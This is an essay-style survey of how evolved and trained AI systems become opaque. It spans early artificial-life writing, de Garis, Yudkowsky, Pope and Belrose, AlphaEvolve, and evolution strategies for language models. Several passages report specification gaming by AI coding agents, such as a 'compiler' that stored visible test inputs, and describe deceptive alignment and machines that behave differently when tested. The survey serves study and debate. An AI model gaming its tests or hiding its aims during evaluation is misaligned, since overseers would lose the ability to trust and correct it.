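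*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem more systematically in AI coding agents. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks with written requirements and a set of visible tests. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of cases, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution.

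Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of gaming, which probably overstates how much gaming occurred. An agent may honestly try to write a database, get each feature working and fail to combine them. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as we would expect if part of the gap came from lack of skill. Some cases were much clearer examples of gaming, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the visible test inputs in a table instead of compiling programs. Giving agents more time to search did not reliably remove the gap, and the worst cases often became more severe.

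### Finding and fixing the failures

In most of these cases, the experimenters found the problem and fixed it by changing the score or the test conditions. Sims's creatures went on to evolve many realistic ways of moving, and GenProg eventually produced real repairs. This is good evidence that evolutionary search can still be useful despite specification gaming.

But a corrected score can still have flaws, as Krcah and Ofria both found. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

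Repeated correction worked well for most of the others because a failed experiment did little harm, they could run it again, and they recognised the failure when they saw it. Someone who discovers the fault only after people rely on the system is in a worse position, even if the score is easy to correct. Lehman and colleagues recommend looking for loopholes as an opponent would, regularly watching what simulated solutions do, and supervising evolutionary search carefully wherever safety is at stake.

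Gaming can become less frequent as selection continues. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a line of agents that repeatedly rewrote the software around their language model. The researchers had tried to limit gaming by using one score to guide an agent's work and another to decide which agents to keep. When they tested the agents on writing kernels, a task not used for selection, later agents gamed the score less often than earlier ones. The researchers could not identify which rewrites had caused the improvement.

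## How opacity became an AI safety argument

Most researchers who caught an evolved system gaming its score changed the score and carried on. From the 1990s, a few people asked what would happen if someone grew a far more capable machine and could not tell what it was doing. Their first warnings were about machines that reproduce, fight or outthink us, and opacity only gradually became the main concern.

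### Artificial life that evolves by itself

In *Artificial Life* (1990), Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, predicted that a new class of organisms would emerge within fifty to a hundred years. They meant robots, computer programs and genetically engineered creatures that people would design at first, but that would then reproduce and evolve into something else.

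They estimated that a brain has ten billion neurons, each switching at 100 bits per second, or a trillion bits per second in total. Computers had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so they expected one to match the brain in about 2025. If their figure for the brain was a thousand times too low, the date would be only twenty years later. They found it much harder to predict when anyone would write suitable software.

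Farmer and Belin counted it as an advantage of artificial life that people know everything about an organism inside a computer and can dissect or alter it at will, which biologists cannot do with a living animal. They did not think such organisms would be hard to understand.

Military use frightened them. They retold the plot of Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which two sides in an arms race build self-reproducing satellites that evolve into a hostile ecology around their planet. They wrote that once such weapons existed, dismantling them might be impossible even if everyone agreed to it. Knowing how the weapons worked would be of limited help, because if each machine built one copy a month, an army would have to destroy more than half of them every month just to reduce their number.

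Farmer and Belin still hoped that people would create artificial life, and thought our successors might be "glorious, enlightened creatures". They expected humans to shape the organisms' innate drives, at least at first. Later writers doubted that people who grow a machine would know which drives they had given it.

### De Garis's artificial brain

Hugo de Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, asked whether people should build "artilects", his word for artificial intellects that could become far cleverer than we are. He expected an artilect to make random changes to itself and keep the ones that worked. These changes might alter its "moral circuits", and only a greater intellect than ours could follow the consequences. He thought it naive to expect such a machine to be docile.

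In this article, the opacity comes from the gap in intelligence and from the machine's changes to itself, so it would arise even if engineers had designed the first artilect part by part. The argument is weakest where it relies on random changes. A machine that cares about something has a reason to reject any change that it foresees would make it stop caring. De Garis anticipated this objection, arguing that the machine has nothing higher than its highest-level structures with which to judge a change to them, and that survival might be the only test left. But a machine could judge a proposed change by its current aims, as people do when they refuse a drug that would alter their character.

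De Garis was soon evolving neural networks himself at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. His small networks made a simulated four-legged creature walk, turn, peck at food and mate. In *CAM-Brain: ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), he reported that almost every network he tried to evolve had worked. He planned to join thousands of such networks into an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001.

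He defended this plan with a principle he called complexity independence. As long as the score keeps rising, the internal complexity of the evolving system does not matter, so people can build things too complex for them to design. He admitted that this "may not be good science, because its products tend to be black boxes". The principle is correct, but it depends on the score continuing to rise, and Friedberg's machine had shown how easily a search can get stuck.

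*An artificial brain* (De Garis and Korkin, 2001) describes a computer with 72 reprogrammable chips, intended to evolve neural networks. Each candidate network grew inside a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, with six bits per cell directing the growth of its branches. These 82,944 bits, together with other settings, formed a string of about 100,000 bits. The machine tested about a hundred candidates per generation for several hundred generations, and finished a network of up to about a thousand neurons in roughly a second.

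In a software simulation of this method, one task was to output a long run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s and so on. The best network made mistakes only at the switches, where it was three steps late the first time and one step late after that. Another network had to trace a random curve and followed it fairly well, but only for a limited time.

The whole brain was to have 64,000 of these networks, with 75 million neurons in total, and to control a robot kitten. People would decide what each network was for and how to connect the networks. Specifying them all, at half an hour each, would take people 32,000 hours, while the machine would take about 18 hours to evolve them. Anyone reading the plans would therefore know what each network was for, but not how it worked.

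Knowing the purpose of every part was not enough to predict how the whole would behave. Bioprocess Online's *Robotic Brains Brewing At Academic, R&D Labs* (1999) reported that the developers could not say exactly how the brain would perform once they linked it to the kitten. De Garis (2000) wrote in an email that he had no experience yet of combining many networks. The billion-neuron brain did not appear in 2001. By 2008, de Garis was starting a new project in China with 15,000 networks, less than a quarter of the earlier number.

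Hugo de Garis's *The Artilect War* (2008) predicts a war between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects (artificial intellects), and "Terrans", who want to stop them. One argument he gives the Terrans is that engineers will probably evolve artilects, so their behaviour will be too complex to predict, which makes them potentially threatening.

The last step of the argument needs more support, though. The halve-or-triple rule is harmless, even though nobody can predict how many steps it will take from a large starting number. An unpredictable machine is dangerous only if it might do something harmful and people could not stop it in time. De Garis's forecast of billions of deaths is weaker still, because he extrapolated it from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars.

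In *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, de Garis said, "I feel I am part of the problem". He thought that helping to pioneer brain building gave him a duty to warn the public about it. The profile is sceptical about his politics and suggests that any future world war is more likely to be about religion, money or national pride.

### The same observation without the alarm

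Others who evolved software or wrote about it noticed the opacity but were not especially worried. In the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), one speaker described investment rules that had evolved through thousands of generations on market data and could, he claimed, outperform experienced analysts. Nobody could predict what the final generation would do without running the whole process, which took powerful computers several weeks. He concluded that the systems were unpredictable but intelligent, just like humans. Good had expressed a similar view forty years earlier, when he suggested that we credit a machine with judgement if we don't fully understand its logic.

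The blog essay *the dichotomy of design and evolution* (2006) treats opacity as an engineering problem. An evolved system is a black box that people know only through its inputs and outputs. They cannot easily improve its inner workings or even divide it into subsystems without a lot of reverse engineering, and they cannot move a subsystem from one evolved system to another. These are good reasons to prefer a designed machine, but they concern maintenance rather than the harm an evolved machine might do to people.

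### Yudkowsky's case against evolving an AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this missing understanding could be fatal. He wanted people to work out how to build "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably benefits humanity, before anyone built a machine smarter than humans. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled persuading one would-be builder that finding the right fitness function for an evolutionary search was not enough.

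Eliezer Yudkowsky's fullest early statement of this argument is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter he circulated in draft in 2006 and published in 2008. He objected to the two main ways of growing a machine for different reasons. He wrote that neural networks are opaque, and that their inventors had not been thinking about long-term safety when they perfected them. Evolution, he wrote, produces code that does what you ask most of the time under the conditions you tested, but that may also do something else.

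This mattered to him because he expected an advanced AI to rewrite itself many times. Suppose each rewrite has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the machine's goal unchanged. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance that the goal is still unchanged is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and after 5,000 it is less than 1 per cent. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a design that would preserve its goal precisely, and he thought evolution was intrinsically unsuited to producing one. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If people can check the machine between rewrites and restore an earlier version, the errors need not accumulate.

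Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about a network the US Army supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It correctly classified every photograph the researchers had kept back for testing, but did no better than chance on new ones. In the original set, the photographs with tanks had all come from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky noted that the story might be apocryphal, so it is not evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

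Yudkowsky used it against Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had suggested training machines to recognise human happiness and then rewarding them for causing it. He objected that such a machine might prefer vast numbers of tiny smiling faces to happy people. In the email exchange *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky wrote that the problem was general to this kind of training and that anyone could claim some unspecified better algorithm would avoid it. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem and was relying on primitive networks that "fail trivially".

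Both were partly right. A network capable enough to be dangerous would be able to tell a person from a drawing of a smile, but which of the two it pursued would still depend on what its training rewarded.

Yudkowsky also attacked people who saw opacity as a strength. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a 2008 essay later collected in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, he recalled a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky told him that not knowing how your AI works is bad, and that if you built one that way, you would have no grounds for predicting a good outcome.

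That is a fair criticism of the man's reasoning, but it did not provide an alternative. Nobody has built a highly capable AI from the kind of exact theory Yudkowsky wanted, and the engineers who worked without such a theory used the method he distrusted.

### A lender that nobody can audit

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Yudkowsky applied the same worry to an imagined bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank says discrimination is impossible because the program is never given an applicant's race. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten apparently equally qualified people apply, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

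If a program that screens applicants appears to discriminate by race, finding out why may be nearly impossible when the program is a complicated neural network or was produced by evolutionary search. If it is a decision tree, which applies a fixed series of tests, an auditor can read the tests and might discover that one checks whether an applicant used to live in a poor neighbourhood, which can stand in for race.

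*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a real case in which researchers rejected their most accurate system because it was opaque. In the 1990s, they trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could send the others home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a system that produced readable rules had learned from the same records that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Hospitals had been giving asthmatics with pneumonia intensive treatment, so more of them survived. Sending them home because of the rule would have put them in danger. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they did not know what else it had learned, so they decided not to use it on patients.

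The contrast is less sharp than Bostrom and Yudkowsky made it, because the same method can produce both programs that people can read and programs that they can't. A decision tree with eight questions is easy to follow, but banks often get better predictions by averaging hundreds of large trees, which nobody can read. The bank could still audit such a program by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the former address. If the program approves 80 out of 100 with one address and 30 out of 100 with another, the address affects its decisions.

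But the auditor has to think of varying the address. With 40 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, the auditor could vary any one of them, any of 780 pairs, or any of 9,880 groups of three. The auditor can see which of these the program uses if it is a short tree, but has to guess if it is a black box. The pneumonia researchers had the same difficulty, since they were unlikely to think of checking whether a network predicted lower risk for patients with asthma.

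### The argument in four premises

The argument in these writings does not depend on banks, tanks or evolution. It has four premises:

1. Evolution and training select a machine for its behaviour in tests, not for the reasons behind that behaviour.
2. Many different inner mechanisms would produce the same behaviour in those tests.
3. Some of these mechanisms would behave differently in new situations, perhaps harmfully.
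4. Makers who cannot read the mechanism cannot tell which one they have.

If all four are true, a machine can pass every test and its makers may still not know what it will do in a new situation.

Premise 1 is true of the score, which normally depends only on what the machine outputs, but not quite true of the whole process, because the notation, the starting point and the rules of variation make some mechanisms easier to reach than others. Makers can also score the mechanism itself. When Clune's group penalised connections, for example, their networks evolved to have more separate parts. This gives makers some influence over the mechanism, but a network with few connections can still produce its outputs for bad reasons.

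Premise 2 follows from counting. After a million tests, a machine with 30 yes-or-no inputs still has more than a billion untested input patterns. The machine could give either answer to each of them, so the number of rules that fit all the test results is more than 2 to the power of a billion.

But Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same counting argument would show that trained networks always fail on new examples, since far more networks memorise the training data than learn the pattern in it. In practice, trained networks often do well on new examples. The number of mechanisms that exist is therefore weak evidence about which ones a search tends to find.

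McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained 100 copies of one language network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in a few random starting values and the random order of the examples. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on an ordinary test. But their scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent when the subject and object were swapped, as in judging whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor.

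That strongly supports premise 2 and the main part of premise 3, because the ordinary test had missed large differences that came from chance. It does not show that the differences are harmful. A network that misreads a sentence has made an ordinary mistake, and the damage it does depends on what people have connected the network to.

Premise 4 is the easiest to overstate. Suppose a search finds the mechanism we want nine times in ten and a faulty one otherwise. If both mechanisms pass every test, a pass leaves the odds that we have the right one at 9 to 1. But if the right mechanism always passes a test that the faulty one fails half the time, a pass raises the odds to 18 to 1. Passing twenty such independent tests raises them to more than nine million to one. So makers can sometimes learn which mechanism they have without reading it, but only if they think of tests on which the mechanisms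 differ.

The calculation also fails if the machine behaves differently when someone tests it, as Ofria's digital organisms did. A faulty mechanism that detects tests will pass all twenty, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. A more capable machine could detect a test more easily, so premise 4 is more worrying for advanced systems than for simple ones.

People can avoid the conclusion if they can test every input, as Hillis could with his sorting programs, or if they understand enough of the mechanism to rule out a particular fault, as Thompson and Layzell did. I see no other way around it. The premises apply to gradient descent as well as evolution, and to some extent to a hand-written program that nobody understands any more.

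The conclusion is also limited to the claim that makers may not know what the machine will do. A catastrophe would require the machine to pursue an unwanted aim competently and people to be unable to correct it in time. Wiener had already explained how a machine could act too fast for people to correct it. To argue that a machine could have an unwanted aim, writers on AI safety usually turn to natural evolution.

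### Natural selection and contraception

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants. It gave people desires for sex, sweet food, status and company, which used to lead to descendants fairly reliably, rather than a desire for descendants above everything else. A great many people now use contraception, which separates sex from reproduction, and they can understand what natural selection favoured without caring about it.

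Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) turned this into a theory about trained networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that do well by an objective it represents internally. Evolution is a search process that produced humans, who also search for plans, but to achieve their own goals. Similarly, training might produce a network that makes plans, and its objective might differ from the one the engineers used to train it.

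Their example is a cleaning robot. The engineers want as little dust as possible in the room, but the robot's objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In ordinary rooms both objectives lead to the same behaviour, but if the robot finds a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil.

The paper also describes a worse possibility, "deceptive alignment". A network might have an objective that extends beyond its training, understand that training will change it if it behaves badly, and expect training to end. It would then have a reason to behave well until training ends. In the numbered argument's terms, this mechanism passes every test *because* it has an unwanted aim. Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons to think this could happen but reported no experiment in which it did.

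Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated a simpler failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill but headed for the wrong place. The experiment does not show that the network made plans or had anything like a human desire.

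Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares (2025) wrote the best-known popular version of the argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call today's AI "grown, not crafted" because engineers understand the process that adjusts a network's billions of numbers but not how the finished numbers make it talk. Their main evolutionary example is taste. People like sweetness because sugar gave our ancestors energy, but we later invented sweeteners that provide almost none. They argue that a grown AI would likewise end up wanting strange things its makers never intended, and that a sufficiently powerful one would kill everyone in pursuing them. They conclude that governments should stop the development of such AI worldwide.

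The analogy with human evolution shows that a search can produce a capable mind that does not want what the search selected for, but a single case cannot show how often this happens. The evidence from this case is also mixed. Many people want children, and with more than eight billion people alive, our species has so far been extremely successful in evolutionary terms. But the United Nations reported in 2024 that in more than half of all countries and areas, women were having fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number needed to replace the population.

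### Genes and gradients

Pope and Belrose think the comparison with evolution is misleading. In *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Pope argued that evolution could shape people's values only indirectly, by changing genes that influence how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person then acquired values over a lifetime of experience. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, which is too little information to specify each of the roughly hundred trillion connections in an adult brain.

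Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every connection in the finished network. Pope and Belrose (2023), in *AI Is Easy to Control*, called AI systems "white boxes" for this reason. They added that developers can copy a network, reset it and experiment on it in ways that nobody can with a person. For a comparison with humans, they suggested looking at how the brain's reward system shapes a child. The reward system can't adjust individual connections nearly as precisely as gradient descent can, yet it fairly reliably produces adults who care about their family and friends.

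This weakens the analogy as a forecast. An engineer who sees a network learning the wrong aim can add examples and keep training, whereas natural selection had no foresight and couldn't adapt humans to contraception in advance. But the engineer can adjust every connection without learning what the connections do, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by the strengths w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. The right answer is always three times the first input. The second input is irrelevant, but during training it happens to always equal the first, like the clouds in the tank story. The network therefore gets every training example right whenever w₁ + w₂ = 3. If both strengths start at zero, gradient descent changes them equally and stops at 1.5 and 1.5. Given the inputs 2 and 0, the trained network answers 3 instead of 6.

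Gradient descent had direct access to both connections but did not move them to 3 and 0, because nothing in the training data distinguished the two solutions. So the white-box argument does not refute premise 2. But the calculation does support Pope and Belrose in one respect, because anyone who knew the starting point and the rule could have predicted which of the pairs that add up to 3 would result. If researchers learned to make such predictions for large networks, they would need to rely much less on counting mechanisms or on comparisons with evolution.

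Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and the brain, replied to Pope and Belrose in 2023. He thought much of their optimism depended on future systems resembling the language models of the time, and he expected future AI to learn in other ways. On that view, evidence that today's networks are controllable may have little bearing on the machines that people worry about most.

### A laboratory head's version

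Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a more practical argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that outsiders are often alarmed, and rightly so, to learn that developers don't understand how their own AI works. He credited his colleague Chris Olah with saying that these systems are grown more than they are built. Developers set the conditions, but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

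Amodei argued that opacity makes it hard to settle whether a grown AI will have the wrong goals. Neither people who fear deceptive AI nor people who dismiss the fear can prove their case by pointing to what is inside a network. He also mentioned more ordinary problems, including one similar to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's bank example. Where the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, they can't use a system that nobody can explain.

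He thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he wanted interpretability, research that explains a network from its internal workings, to detect most problems reliably by 2027. His argument accepts premise 4 for the present but treats it as something research can change. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion because his company sells AI systems and does interpretability research. But he gains little by admitting that nobody understands his company's product, which makes that admission more credible.

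In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei again compared training to growing something. He also listed deception and cheating among the behaviours that developers had already seen in tests. But he rejected the claim that training inevitably produces a power-seeking machine, which he considered a vague conceptual argument that people had mistaken for a proof. He thought the danger was real because training is unreliable and can go wrong in many odd ways. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge much the same ignorance about what training produces, but are far more confident about the outcome.

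### Whether they got it from the 1960s

These authors knew some of the older texts but seldom drew on their remarks about opacity. Farmer and Belin cite Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* and two works of fiction by Lem. They do not cite Clarke's *2001*, which has artificial brains that nobody can understand, or anything by Good, Wiener or Turing.

De Garis used the phrase "Ultra Intelligent Machine" in his 1990 subtitle without citing Good, who had popularized it. He did cite *The Mighty Micro*, Christopher Evans's popular book, which discusses such machines, so he may have picked up the phrase there. His remark about black boxes probably came from his own experience, since he had spent several years evolving networks that he couldn't explain.

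De Garis's own ideas reached some of the people who later worked on AI safety. In August 1997, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) described them to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts on which Yudkowsky also wrote. The post is about the race to build artilects and the conflict over them. It is evidence that de Garis's warning circulated, but not that Yudkowsky got his objection to evolved AI from it.

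Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter cites Good's 1965 paper for the idea of an "intelligence explosion", but makes no comparable use of Good's view that designers may not understand a machine's judgement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, quoted Wiener's 1960 sentence about purposes in *Human Compatible* (2019), but to discuss badly chosen objectives. Amodei attributed the comparison with growing to Olah, though he titled the part of his 2026 essay about uncontrolled AI "I'm sorry, Dave", HAL's line when it refuses to obey in the film of *2001*.

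It therefore seems likely that several people independently rediscovered the point while working on machines they could not explain, although the lack of citations does not rule out influence. Independent rediscovery makes the basic observation more credible, because Turing, de Garis and Olah worked on very different systems. Agreement among later safety writers is weaker evidence. Yudkowsky wrote with both Bostrom and Soares, and the institute he co-founded employed Soares and one of Hubinger's co-authors, so they had been discussing the argument with one another for years.

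## What today's AI systems show about the predictions

The strongest AI systems in October 2026 are grown, but evolutionary search has played little part in growing them. Engineers choose a network's layout, usually a transformer, and gradient descent adjusts the connections while the network predicts the next piece of text across a huge collection of human writing. The engineers then train the network by reward, for instance by giving it mathematics problems and making successful kinds of answer more likely.

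Good's prediction of vast neural circuitry fits today's systems better than the other early forecasts about method, though his dates were much too early. He also thought that designers would need a better understanding of the brain or of human thought to build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every person at everything. Engineers have got a long way without that understanding, but they haven't built such a machine, so today's systems can't settle whether he was right. Turing's series of child machines resembles the way a company moves from one model to its successor.

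Fogel was mostly wrong about evolutionary search, but the task he chose was surprisingly close to the one used today. His machines had to predict the next symbol in a series, and language models get most of their training the same way. Language models show that a machine can learn many other skills from this task, at least when the symbols are human writing and the machine is large enough.

This history shows which method people got to work first. It is weaker evidence about what evolutionary search could do, because companies have put far more money and computation into gradient descent than anyone has put into evolving a mind.

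### AlphaEvolve

Evolutionary search is used in current work, mostly to improve programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to code and automatic tests score the results. The user supplies a complete starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the fitness function.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate one cycle with a program that trains a network to classify images:

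1. AlphaEvolve takes a parent program from its database, along with an earlier program to serve as inspiration. The parent's network classifies 86.2 per cent of the images correctly, and the earlier program's network 79.6 per cent.
2. It puts both programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions to suggest an improvement.
3. The language model replies with new lines of code to replace particular old ones. In the illustration, it doubles the number of blocks in the network from three to six and changes the training rule to discourage large connection strengths.
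4. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements, runs the new program and scores it.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database, from which it can draw parents for later cycles.

The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one. Quick tests can eliminate bad candidates before the slower ones begin.

Because a language model proposes the changes, far fewer are wasted than if they were random, and a run needs only thousands of candidates. Selection still matters. The system did worse on both problems tested when the researchers repeatedly gave the model the original program instead of evolved ones. It also did worse on one of the problems when they used only a small language model.

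AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method needs 64 multiplications for two 4-by-4 grids. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4-by-4 grids. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. The saving grows when a computer repeatedly splits large grids into smaller ones. Grids of 1,024 by 1,024 allow five levels of splitting, so AlphaEvolve's method needs 48⁵ multiplications, about 10 per cent fewer than the 49⁵ that Strassen's needs.

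AlphaEvolve evolved a program that uses gradient descent to look for such methods, rather than evolving this method directly. Fifteen mutations improved the program, for example by adding random noise and a penalty that pulls the numbers towards whole or half values. A network also trained by gradient descent proposed the changes, and evolution chose among them.

The researchers also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Some of the improvements were small. In eleven dimensions, for instance, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

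Google uses some of the evolved programs itself. One sped up an important calculation in training its Gemini models by 23 per cent on average, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports many other uses. In one, AlphaEvolve helped a neural network find workable solutions to a problem in running electricity grids more than 88 per cent of the time, up from 14 per cent.

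These are the company's own figures, and a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some support, describing an openly available system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. Google also sells AlphaEvolve to other organisations. An update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced its general release in July 2026.

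People still have to define what counts as a good solution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the user's evaluator the "fitness function", and AlphaEvolve cannot work on a problem without one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and the scores that would best guide the search to valid solutions. Language models can make sensible changes to many lines of code at once, which reduces Toffoli's problem of knowing which intermediate steps to reward but does not remove it.

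### A readable product from an opaque source

Another of AlphaEvolve's programs helps decide which computer in Google's data centres should run each new job. For each available machine, let c be the fraction of its free processing power that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler favours the machine with the highest score.

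Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free, so c is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. A scores higher because the job would use equal proportions of its free processors and memory. On B, the job would use half the processors but leave most of the memory, and later jobs might be unable to use what is left. A third machine with 20 processors and 40 gigabytes free would score −2.2, higher than both, so the rule also gives higher scores to emptier machines.

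Anyone who knows a little algebra can work this out. The formula alone doesn't show why this balance suits Google's jobs better than another, so the engineers relied on a simulator and on recent data that the search had not used for that. They then introduced the rule everywhere and found that it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. According to Novikov and colleagues, the engineers preferred the rule to a neural network trained by reward partly because people could understand, predict and correct it more easily.

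Nobody can fully explain how the language model came to propose this formula. That matters little here, because the engineers can read the formula itself, and the scheduler applies it only to machines it has already found able to run the job. A model that nobody fully understands can therefore produce a result that people can understand, if the result is short and written in readable notation.

Neither condition is guaranteed. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described one of its later circuit designs as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next chips. The Darwin Gödel Machine also evolved readable code, but each agent relied on a language model for much of its work, so reading the code explained only part of an agent's behaviour.

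### Evolving the connections themselves

Evolutionary search can also adjust a language model directly. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models, which means training them a little further for a particular task. Their method is a descendant of the one Rechenberg used on his plate.

In each round, the computer makes 30 copies of the model and adds a different set of small random changes to the connections of each. It scores the copies on the task and rescales the scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. If εₙ is the set of random changes in copy n, and Zₙ is that copy's rescaled score, the connections θ become

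θ + α × (1/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N),

where N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step.

The single-connection network from the start of this reference shows how this works. Its connection strength is 1, but it should turn an input of 2 into 6, so the right strength is 3. One copy might have a strength of 1.1 and another 0.9, from random changes of +1 and −1 scaled down by a factor of ten. Their squared errors are 14.44 and 17.64, so their rescaled scores are +1 and −1. The average of score times change is (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) / 2 = 1, so with α = 0.1 the strength rises from 1 to 1.1, closer to 3.

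This process discards every copy. It moves the original towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly, so it estimates by trial and error the slope that gradient descent would calculate.

Qiu and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two common reward-based training methods that use gradient descent. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by five of the seven models. Each model's name includes its approximate size in billions of connection strengths. The GRPO figures are for groups of 30 answers.

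| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, the evolution strategy gained an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO. In most cases it needed less than a fifth as many trials to reach the same performance. The researchers used the same settings for it every time but had to search for good settings for PPO and GRPO.

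Surprisingly, 30 copies were enough. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more on networks a thousandth of the size, and 30 random directions cover almost none of a space with billions of dimensions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few dimensions may matter when fine-tuning a language model. If they are right, the evolution strategy works because gradient descent has already prepared the network. All seven models had been through ordinary training first, so the experiment does not show that evolution could produce a language model from random connections.

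Qiu and colleagues also rewarded one model for answers as short as the shortest correct ones, using a score that measured only length. When trained with GRPO and little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, it sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which is specification gaming. When trained with the evolution strategy, it did not game the score, even without such a penalty. The researchers' explanation is that the evolution strategy favours regions where many slightly different models score well, and small changes to a model that games the score usually make it score worse. This is plausible but untested, and the result comes from one model with four runs per setting.

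Later papers disagree about the side effects. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argues that evolution strategies make models lose abilities they already had, and criticises Qiu and colleagues for relying mostly on one set of problems and not thoroughly examining how a model deteriorates with continued training. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models largely keep those abilities under suitable settings, and attributes the earlier losses to fitting the training problems too closely. It also found that, given several attempts at each problem, models trained with an evolution strategy solve a wider range of problems than models trained with GRPO, though GRPO is strong when only one attempt counts. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that the two methods can reach similar accuracy by changing a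 model's connections in different ways. Together, these results make the large advantage in Countdown look less general.

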